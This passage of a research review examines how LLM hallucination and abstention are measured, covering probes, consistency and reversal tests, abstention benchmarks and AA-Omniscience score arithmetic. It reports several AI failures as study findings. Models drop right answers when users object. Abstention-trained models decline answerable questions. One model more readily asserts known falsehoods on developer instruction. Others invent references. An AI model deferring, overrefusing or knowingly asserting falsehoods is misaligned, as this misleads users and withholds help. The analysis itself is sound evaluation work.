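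These measurements partly support both sides of the dispute. Post-trained models still use their base models' representations of facts and of truth, and neurons linked to hallucination and toxicity remain after training, as we would expect if training mainly changed the models' outputs. But the models also had correct answers that they could not produce, and training that lets a model produce them does more than make it answer less often.

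Suppose researchers switched off search, made the model answer every question, and measured *K*, the ranking score from *Inside-Out*, before and after a change that halved the errors in the 1,000-question example. The two possibilities imply different results for *K*.

| Change | *K* from internal states | *K* from output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new facts | Rises | Rises |
| Recalling stored facts better | Stays the same | Rises |
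| Abstaining more often | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Looking answers up | Stays the same | Stays the same |

In practice, the internal score would separate learning from recall imperfectly, because it can also rise when existing knowledge becomes easier for a probe to read. For example, the same truthfulness direction worked much better on statements about cities after post-training, although there was no sign that Llama had learned any geography. Using one probe for both versions of the model would at least rule out differences between probes as the cause of a rise.

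Probes have more general weaknesses. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Cavus and colleagues cite, showed that a probe can reach high accuracy even on random labels, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of what the model represents. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the property of interest. *Abstention geometry*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a direction that seems to encode whether a question is answerable may instead encode something like plausibility.

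The most serious problem for claims about knowledge is that a probe can detect information that the model never uses. An internal state may contain enough information to identify "Volvo Buses" as the right answer even if no later layer uses it. Whether this counts as knowledge depends partly on the definition. If knowing a fact means being able to produce it reliably, Gemma did not know who made the bus, although it had stored information from which a separate classifier could work out the answer. That information is useful mainly as an indication of what better training might achieve.

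Most of these experiments also used small models, with fewer than ten billion parameters, and Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that the balance between storage and recall changes as models grow. Du and colleagues compared base models with versions that had received general post-training, whose aims included following instructions, refusing harmful requests and being truthful. Their results may not hold for a model trained specifically against hallucination.

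The models from the abstention experiments would suit such a comparison, because they are open and of about the same size. TruthRL barely changed the number of right answers Llama gave without documents, so both versions of *K* should stay about the same. But training with the right-or-wrong reward gave Llama many more right answers on NaturalQuestions. If that came from better recall, *K* from output probabilities should rise towards *K* from internal states. If Llama had only become better at guessing, its output probabilities might improve on questions where a name or a date suggests the answer, but not on questions without such clues.

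## Tests of whether correct answers carry over to related questions

Anyone can test a corrected answer by asking related questions, without examining the model's internals. Gemma tended to name BMW as the maker of the B58 bus. Suppose training leads it to answer "Volvo" instead. If the model has learned or recalled the fact, it should also answer correctly when the question is reworded or when asked which country the maker comes from. If training has only suppressed "BMW" for one wording of the question, the old error should reappear in answers to related questions, for instance when a user asks what year BMW stopped making the bus.

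A test result may not show whether a model has the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows on one occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because the question was confusing, and a base model may fail it because it can't reply in the required format. Passing one test does not establish the ability either. To find out what fine-tuning did, researchers have to run the same test on the same model before and after it.

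### Rewording the question

Calderon and colleagues' four-question test already requires a model to answer correctly when a question about a fact is reworded. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models reword questions themselves. In one test, the model edits a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes the right answer, then has to solve the edited question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. These scores are rough, with standard errors of about 0.15. A low score may also come from poor editing, since a model that accidentally leaves a right option in the question is correct to choose it over "None of the above".

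A model that named BMW under every wording would pass a consistency test even if BMW was wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig also measured how often each model repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed in models' answers to clinical cases. The more consistent models repeated more of those mistakes.

Abstention also depends on wording. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option to a question is enough to make models abstain, and attributes this to the presence of an extra option rather than its meaning. One model chose the option for 42.4% of problems in a logic puzzle set but only 0.6% of medical exam questions. A model with a low error rate on a benchmark that offers such an option may therefore make more errors when people ask the same questions in ordinary language.

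### Reversing the question

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the usual example. A model that has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer often can't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

Language models can still have trouble recalling a fact when the question is reversed, but the effect can be fairly small in a strong model. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reversing the question lowered GPT-5's recall of encoded facts by about nine percentage points.

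Some training methods reduce the reversal curse by having the model fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence, so that it also practises predicting A from B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that these methods work only if the training explicitly makes the model predict A. Even then, the model's internal states looked as if it had stored the two directions as separate entries. Passing a reversal test therefore doesn't show that the model has a single record of the fact. A model can also hold a fact securely in one direction and lack it in the other, so failing the test doesn't show that training merely suppressed an error.

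Many reversed questions are also poor tests. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B does not always give a valid question. "Which company made the B58 bus?" has one answer, but "What did Volvo make?" has hundreds. The question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer is a weak test because researchers have quoted it so often that newer training data probably contain the answer in both directions.

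### Facts that depend on the corrected one

Learning a new fact should change a model's answers to some other questions but not to others. After learning that the invented town of Bergadena is in Greece, a model should name Athens as the capital of Bergadena's country and still place Milan in Italy. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether unrelated answers stay the same and found that learning many such facts damaged models' recall about real places. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cohen and colleagues, who call the consequences of changing a stored fact ripple effects.

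A model that has learned the new fact about Bergadena can still get its capital wrong for at least two reasons. It may not know the capital of Greece, which can be checked with a separate question, or it may know both facts and fail to combine them. A right answer can also mislead. If the question were about currency, a model that thought Bergadena was an Italian name would still correctly answer "the euro". And a model that reaches "Athens" by writing out both steps has used the new fact properly, but training may have changed nothing in its weights beyond that fact.

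The same test design works for abstention. A model that declines to say where Bergadena is should also decline to name the capital of Bergadena's country. If it confidently answers "Rome", training has suppressed one reply without removing the guess that Bergadena is in Italy.

### Questions with false premises

The question "In what year did BMW stop making the B58 bus?" includes the old error as a premise. A model that answers with a year has accepted that premise, but this doesn't prove that it failed to detect the error.

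*RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models point out faulty premises in requests for recommendations. It analysed 31,172 responses from seven models that write out their reasoning. When a model identified a faulty premise in its reasoning, it failed to mention the fault in its final answer 27% of the time. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but don't abstain when it can't. In these cases the models have the correct information but don't express it in their answers, so expressing it better would remove some errors even if their understanding stayed the same.

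A test that uses only false premises has the opposite weakness, because a model could pass it by saying that anything unfamiliar doesn't exist. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) look for this mistake with questions about the video game Minecraft. Their 300 unanswerable questions are about additions to the game that appeared after the cut-off date of the documents the models could search. They also checked whether the models might have learned the answers in training. One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but a model without this information should say that it is missing. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8. Qwen3 32B replied that the item was not recognised and would therefore provide 0 points.

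Thakur and colleagues call the second reply a premise denial and count it as a failure, because the model had no grounds for it. When they turned on written reasoning, without search, 8 of 13 models acknowledged missing information significantly less often, and none did so more often. In most cases where a model stopped abstaining, it denied the premise instead. Counting denials as abstentions, a more lenient rule, changes this finding, so the scoring rule can determine whether reasoning appears to make models less honest about what they don't know. Denials might also have been rarer if the prompt had mentioned that the game could contain newer items.

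In the same experiment, one search raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Joren and colleagues' models, by contrast, had abstained less once they had documents. Letting the models in *DeclineCraft* search up to two more times lowered the rate to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed (68.5% to 69.3%). Extra passages about similar items seem to lead models to answer when they should abstain. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching further it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

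### Explaining a concept and using it

Understanding a concept should also carry over from explaining it to using it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that examiners can trust an exam that covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions on a subject because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

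In the formal version, an interpretation *f* of a concept classifies every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer all correctly only if their *f* equals *f*\*. A person who passes the keystone therefore understands the concept. The same conclusion holds for a language model if it can misunderstand the concept only in the ways people do. A model that passes the keystone but interprets the concept incorrectly elsewhere has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake façades of Potemkin villages.

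Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task:

- *Classification*: deciding whether an example fits the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
- *Generation*: producing an example under extra conditions, such as a game in which only one player has a strictly dominant strategy.
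- *Editing*: changing an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, such as completing a haiku with a missing part.

The table shows how often each model failed after defining the concept correctly.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
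| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The paper reports 55% for classification overall because it doubles the error rate on that task, so that guessing gives 100%. The figures above are the error rates before doubling.

The results also varied a good deal by subject. Gemini and Qwen failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude failed none in psychology. Each model produced only one example per concept, so these rates are imprecise. Some games also had to meet numerical conditions, such as having an equilibrium in which a player chooses an action with a given probability, so a failure might reflect poor arithmetic rather than a misunderstanding of equilibrium.

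Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the models had odd but consistent ideas of each concept by asking them to write examples and non-examples, then judge their own work in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini about 2%. In another test, models answered new questions related to ones they had got right, wrote subtly wrong versions of their answers, and graded both. Their grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. This is a lower bound on the problem, because a model may also grade its own mistakes as correct.

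*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, disputes the assumption about people because students often memorise definitions they can't apply and the study has no human baseline. The post also objects to the doubled figures, but it halves the generation and editing rates too, which the paper had not doubled, and so gives 20% for each instead of 40%. Its author still doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time.

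The missing baseline is a serious gap because the argument is about how models differ from people. Mancoridis and colleagues answer part of the objection about memorised definitions. When they extended the keystone to include several correct classifications, models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea to newer models and a different kind of task, puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Models also had to write the rule as a program, judge which of five pairs followed it, create a new pair, repair a corrupted one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

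GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the ordinary puzzles. But these three and two other models passed all five additional tasks on only 21–58% of those puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues wrote, the models passed all five on 1–8%.

Some of this drop is automatic, because a model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Chance variation also matters. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 of the 400 older puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning settings. However, ignorance of the rule can't explain why models frequently contradicted a rule they had already written as a correct program.

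Other tests have found the same gap between stating a method or principle and applying it. In *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), models gave a correct method for comparing decimal numbers but could not reliably carry it out. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on problems from an economic model of competition between firms in different locations. It stated the relevant principle correctly in 18.5–33.3% of cases, depending on the prompt, but turned this into a correct action in only 1 of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini did better, and with one prompt its rates of correct statements and correct actions were both 25.9%. Changing the prompt can therefore narrow the gap in some models.

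In Mancoridis and colleagues' test, fine-tuning the models to correct the 6% of definitions they got wrong would lower the error count. But there is little reason to expect it to improve their performance on the other tasks, where they failed even on concepts they had defined correctly.

### Whether abstention carries over to unfamiliar subjects

A model that has learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge should abstain appropriately even on subjects that its abstention training did not cover. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing information, false premises and outdated facts. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which that training covered. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*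 (2026) cites further work in which abstention learned through instruction tuning did not carry over well to other domains.

Shi and colleagues' results had looked more promising because refusal carried over from mathematics to factual questions, but their test could not rule out blanket refusal. Thakur and colleagues used *DeclineCraft*, which has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions, to test three models that earlier researchers had trained to abstain.

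All three models acknowledged missing information more often than the models they were based on, but attempted fewer of the answerable questions. With one search, the rate of correct abstention was 35.7% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 89.3% for its trained version, Trust-Align 3B. However, Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. On answerable questions that the trained models declined, untrained baselines scored 43.2% and 52.4%, so the trained models declined many questions that the baselines could answer.

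The caution carried over to Minecraft, but much of the ability to tell when to be cautious did not. Models without this training made similar trade-offs between abstaining correctly and attempting answerable questions, so a developer could have got much the same result by choosing a more cautious model.

One of the three, Abstain-R1, had answered solvable questions more accurately than its base model in its developers' own tests. The change of subject or the prompts may explain the difference, because Thakur and colleagues used a different prompt template for Abstain-R1 than for its base model.

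*DeclineCraft* also shows that models can answer more accurately without getting better at abstaining correctly. Among 20 models with public weights, the larger ones gave more accurate answers (a correlation of 0.60), but size had no significant correlation with correct abstention. Neither did release date across all 27 models.

### When a user objects

One test checks whether a model keeps its right answers when a user objects. The tester asks a question, replies without giving a reason that the answer seems wrong, and counts how many right and wrong answers the model changes. If the model has usable information about its own reliability, it should mostly change the wrong ones. If it changes both equally often, it is only deferring to the user.

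Models sometimes abandon right answers when a user objects. In *H-Neurons*, Gao and colleagues found that models generally did this more often when neurons linked to hallucination were more active. The experiment changed the neurons' activity without teaching the models different facts, so a model that gives in to an objection may still have the right answer stored. Keeping a right answer proves little on its own, because a model that rarely changes its answers would also keep its wrong ones.

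A model trained to abstain can also retreat to "I don't know", which isn't counted as an error even though the user loses a right answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) shows that conversational pressure can raise or lower abstention rates. When the evidence was neutral, a confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points compared with a conversation without that hint. An insisting user raised the rate by 41.3 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. But that user also asked the model to confirm a claim, so part of the increase may come from models replying that they could not confirm it, rather than from the pressure.

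### Making the model answer what it declined

The most direct check on abstention training is to make the model answer every question it now declines. Suppose it declines 100 questions. Before training, it got 10 of them right and 90 wrong, and when asked again it repeated 75 of the wrong answers. The table shows three possible results after training.

| Right | Same wrong answer as before | Different wrong answer | Likely explanation |
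|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 15 | Training suppressed the old errors |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | The old errors have gone, but nothing correct has replaced them |
| 40 | 45 | 15 | The model has learned facts or recalls them better |

Asking the original model twice is essential because its answers can vary without any training. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, so a fourth date after training would not show that training had changed the model. The original model also needs the same instruction to answer as the trained model, because adding the instruction changes the prompt. Even an increase in right answers could come from better guessing, particularly in multiple-choice tests.

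Several experiments come close to this design. In one, Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA and required it to guess when unsure. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, it correctly answered about 9% of the questions it had previously declined.

In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) report a similar figure for a system that searches for evidence and then answers or abstains. When they forced it to answer, it was right on 10.94% of the questions it had declined and 53.84% of those it had answered. Both results suggest that these models mostly decline questions they would get wrong. Neither shows whether the models would have given the same wrong answers before they learned to abstain.

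Che and colleagues chose questions their model could answer reliably before training. When they forced it to answer after training, it still got nearly all of them right, so the training had suppressed correct answers without erasing them. But this test covered only questions the model could already answer, and none of these results comes from comparing a model's wrong answers, question by question, before and after abstention training.

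A forced-answer test also measures only how well a model answers, not how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) measured the two separately in models trained only to answer more accurately. Accuracy consistently improved, but the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved in some cases and declined in others. The overall trade-off between answering and making errors improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure, so the gains in accuracy often outweighed the declines in that ability.

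## Error rates of released models

Outsiders can't retrain most commercial models or read their internal states, so they have to judge the models largely by published scores. AA-Omniscience is more informative than most benchmarks because Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for it, and readers can use any two of them to calculate the percentages of answers that were right, wrong or neither.

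### The questions and the three scores

The *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrites or removes the faulty ones. For example, it revised a question about a contract law case on remoteness of damage to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020, so that only one answer fits. It removed a question about when Python 3.13's documentation was last modified, because the answer depends on one source rather than on knowledge of the subject.

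Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. To keep the set hard, they tested the questions on models from many companies. If they dropped questions that 2025 models could answer, this lowered the scores of those models in particular, and some of the apparent improvement since then comes from how the questions were chosen.

Models answer from memory, without documents or tools. The prompt says that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Another language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the response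 counts as not attempted.

Let *R*, *P*, *W* and *N* be the percentages of responses in these four groups, in that order. Then:

- accuracy is *R*;
- the net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, is *R* − *W*;
- the hallucination rate is *W* / (*P* + *W* + *N*), or *W* / (100 − *R*).

The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the prompt, but this prompt doesn't. A model that declined every question would get a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first results. The lowest attempt rate of any tested model was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

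Partially correct answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate, but not as wrong answers. A model can therefore lower its rate by being less precise, for instance by answering 25 when it is uncertain about 24.8.

### What a hallucination rate of 86% means

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 57%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 20, so it answered 37% of the questions wrongly. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 6%. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions it did not answer correctly, was 37/43, or 86%.

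The 86% figure covers only the 43 questions that GPT-5.5 didn't get right. It gave a wrong answer to 86% of these instead of admitting that it didn't know. 57 of its 94 definite answers were right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, 33. Its accuracy was at most 56%, so it gave at most 23 wrong answers per 100 questions.

By September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. Whatever its accuracy, it gave at most about one wrong answer per 100 questions. But the rate is almost no guide to how many it got right. The model could have answered 5 of every 100 questions correctly, about 1 wrongly, and declined or partly answered the other 94, or it could have answered 50 of every 100 correctly and one in every 200 wrongly.

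Five right answers is the more realistic guess, because Calderon and colleagues found that a Gemma model of the same size had failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts in their test, and AA-Omniscience asks about more specialised topics. MiniCPM5-1B therefore probably ranked first by declining to answer nearly every question. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low accuracy and a low hallucination rate may still be useful in systems with search, because they can pass on the questions they can't answer.

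Comparing two models' rates is also difficult because each rate covers only the questions that model failed. GPT-5.5 failed 43 in every 100, and MiniCPM5-1B probably failed almost all of them. A knowledgeable model may also be unusually likely to guess on the questions it fails, since it has often seen the subject in training. Fan and colleagues found that models guessed more about obscure works that exist than about invented ones.

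### Standings in late 2026

Version 1.1 of the benchmark, released in October 2026, leaves out the questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, most models score lower as a result, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, with a net score of 43 on the old version in September and 46 on the new one. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since Jackson and colleagues ran the original test ten times on a sample of models and the net scores barely changed.

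At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%), Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54). The table converts the published scores into numbers per 100 questions. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, so if *R* is its number of right answers, *R* − 0.11 × (100 − *R*) = 54, and *R* is about 59. The limits for Argon follow from its net score, which was at most 46, the score that put Fable 5.1 in third place.

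| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or unanswered | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 49 | 2–4 | at least 49 | at most 46 | 4% |

Argon's very low rate therefore came with right answers to fewer than half of the questions.

Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon ranks higher because each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one. If the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point, Fable 5.1 would rank higher.

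The difference in accuracy doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 has stored more facts, since Carbon left many more questions unanswered. To match Fable 5.1's accuracy, Carbon would have to get about a quarter of the 37 questions it left unanswered right when made to answer them. Earlier results suggest a lower rate, since GPT-5-mini and Park and colleagues' system were right on only about one in ten of the questions they had declined. At that rate, Carbon would gain about 4 right answers and still be about 5 behind. Running the test again without allowing abstention would settle whether Fable 5.1 has stored more facts.

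Developers could have trained on some of the questions, because Artificial Analysis released 600 of them to help laboratories develop more reliable models, according to its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). But across 86 models, net scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the correlation between the two was 0.991. These results show no sign of a general advantage from training on the published questions, although developers may have trained their models on similar ones.

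### Which models knew more and which abstained more

Comparisons within the first version of the benchmark are safer. The next table gives numbers per 100 questions, again calculated from the published scores. "High", "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Date of scores | Right | Wrong | Partial or unanswered | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
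| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | 86% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 | 73% |

GPT-5.5 made fewer errors than GPT-5 and left fewer questions unanswered, so abstention can't explain the improvement. It gave 18 more right answers per 100 questions. At most 6 can be due to its attempting more questions, so at least 12 must have replaced wrong answers. It had learned more facts, recalled them better or guessed better, but its hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%.

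Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1, right answers nearly doubled and wrong answers fell by 7 per 100 questions, but the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%. Judged only by the hallucination rate, both companies' models would seem to have become worse.

OpenAI's next large improvement depended more on abstention. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 and an accuracy of at most 65%, so it gave at most 21 wrong answers per 100 questions. That was at least 16 fewer than GPT-5.5 gave, but Astra gave at most 8 more right answers, so partial or missing answers must have risen from 6 to at least 14. Astra may also have known more than GPT-5.5, but at least half of the reduction in errors came from questions it declined or answered only partly.

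The Decoder described factual accuracy as a weak spot of Claude Opus 5, whose hallucination rate was 50%, 14 points higher than that of Opus 4.8. Yet Opus 5 scored 7 points higher overall on AA-Omniscience. If Opus 4.8 got 50 of every 100 questions right, its 36% hallucination rate means that it answered 18 of the other 50 wrongly, for a net score of 32. Opus 5 would then have a net score of 39, which at a 50% rate means about 59 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The 14-point increase in hallucination rate would therefore correspond to about 9 more right answers and only 2 more wrong ones. Starting from an accuracy of 40% or 60% gives much the same result.

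Higher accuracy can also come from a greater willingness to answer. Anthropic reports that on factual questions without documents, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The extra right answers are weak evidence that it knows more, because Mythos 5 might have correctly answered some of the questions it skipped. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to assert something it knows is false when a developer instructs it to and it judges the harm to be low. Error rates measured when models are told to be careful may not hold under other instructions.

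Earlier models also showed a higher hallucination rate alongside higher accuracy. According to Library Learning Space, a September 2024 study in *Nature* found that larger and more refined models were more accurate, partly because of fine-tuning with human feedback. But these models were also less likely to avoid a question, so wrong answers made up a larger share of the responses that weren't accurate. That share is close to what Artificial Analysis now calls the hallucination rate.

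### Repeating old tests on new models

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then using GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These rarely invented a reference, although some models still do. In a blog post about the retest, also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the rate of invented references for the best models as zero or close to it.

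Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings, including one on invented references, on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date, then divided the line's value in September 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A ratio of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared. They called a finding expired if the ratio was 0.2 or less.

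By this standard, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had strengthened. An expired finding can still be true of individual models, because the classification depends on the trend. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises *Nature*'s coverage, puts the average lifetime of a finding at about 16 months after publication.

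The findings that models miscount letters and give up a right answer when challenged no longer hold. The reversal curse, errors on questions that combine two facts, invented names of software packages and hallucinations about specialised subjects have weakened but not disappeared. Experiments on models from 2023 or 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how often current models make these mistakes.

### General improvement or a targeted fix

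A better result on the original prompts could mean that models have improved in general, or that developers have trained them on those particular failures. Many of the 50 findings were famous, and published examples of them may have entered the training data. Queen and Zou ran the same setup on every model, which makes the new results comparable with the old ones but can't distinguish a general improvement from a targeted fix. Telling these apart requires new variants of each test that the developers could not have seen.

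An experiment on a different behaviour illustrates why it matters to try variants of a test. Anthropic had found that conversations between two copies of a Claude model tended to drift towards spiritual themes, and it repeated this test on later models. In *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, Korpman (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 5% for such behaviour in these conversations but 98% in monologues by a single copy. Repeating the original test alone would have suggested that the behaviour had almost gone. By Opus 4.8, the monologue score had also fallen, to 3.5%, although other prompts could still bring the behaviour back.

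Rates of invented references also depend on the prompt. ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어* reports on GhostCite, a study by researchers at Nankai and Tsinghua universities. They had 13 models produce 375,440 references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan, with 22% for Claude 4 and 51% for GPT-5. The models did worst on recent work, and 98.75% of the references dated 2025 were false.

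These figures don't contradict Queen and Zou's, because GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are newer than the versions in GhostCite and the prompts were different. Running both sets of prompts on both generations of models would show how much each difference matters. If the new models rarely invented references with either set, that would be good evidence of a general improvement. If they did well only with the 2023 prompts, a targeted fix would be a more likely explanation.

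The breadth of the retest is some evidence of general improvement, because developers are unlikely to have aimed a separate fix at each of the 39 findings that expired or weakened. One of these was that models left more questions unanswered in Arabic than in English. UA.News reports that models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematical problems only about six weeks after researchers described the habit. That left developers little time to respond to the paper, though they may have noticed the problem earlier. But three findings became stronger, including that models prefer their own writing when they act as judges.

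A model may have a low share of fake references because it recalls more real papers or because it cites fewer and safer ones. Counting the real references in each review would help to distinguish these explanations, as counting supported claims did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A real reference may also fail to support the claim it accompanies, a common failure on HalluHard.

### Fewer invented references per model, more in print

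New models have almost stopped inventing references, but invented references have become more common in published papers. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, led an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, there were about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and 57 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A reference counted as fabricated if its title was in none of four large databases.

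Both trends can be real. A paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so those from early 2026 reflect the models of 2025 or earlier. Topaz also points out that people don't always use the newest models. And if the share of fake references fell by half while ten times as many authors relied on models, the total would increase fivefold. The audit can't identify where each fake reference came from, and it lists paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) and changes in indexing as possible contributors.

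### What differs between two released models

Scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 can show that one model answers more questions correctly, but not why, because a new model may have more parameters, newer or better training data, longer reasoning and different post-training all at once. In the TruthRL experiments, by contrast, each version of Llama started from the same weights, so the differences between them came from the training.

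Companies keep many of these details secret. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers systematically identify threats to their inferences, explain how they addressed them, and justify their choice of models. Outsiders studying a closed model can name possible confounding factors but often can't remove them.

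Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in the first AA-Omniscience results. Artificial Analysis suggested that its size might be the reason, since Elon Musk had said that it has three trillion parameters. This is plausible, because Calderon and colleagues found that larger models store more facts. But xAI's training data and methods also differ from those of its competitors, which could also explain the result. Larger models don't always get better net scores, either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less often.

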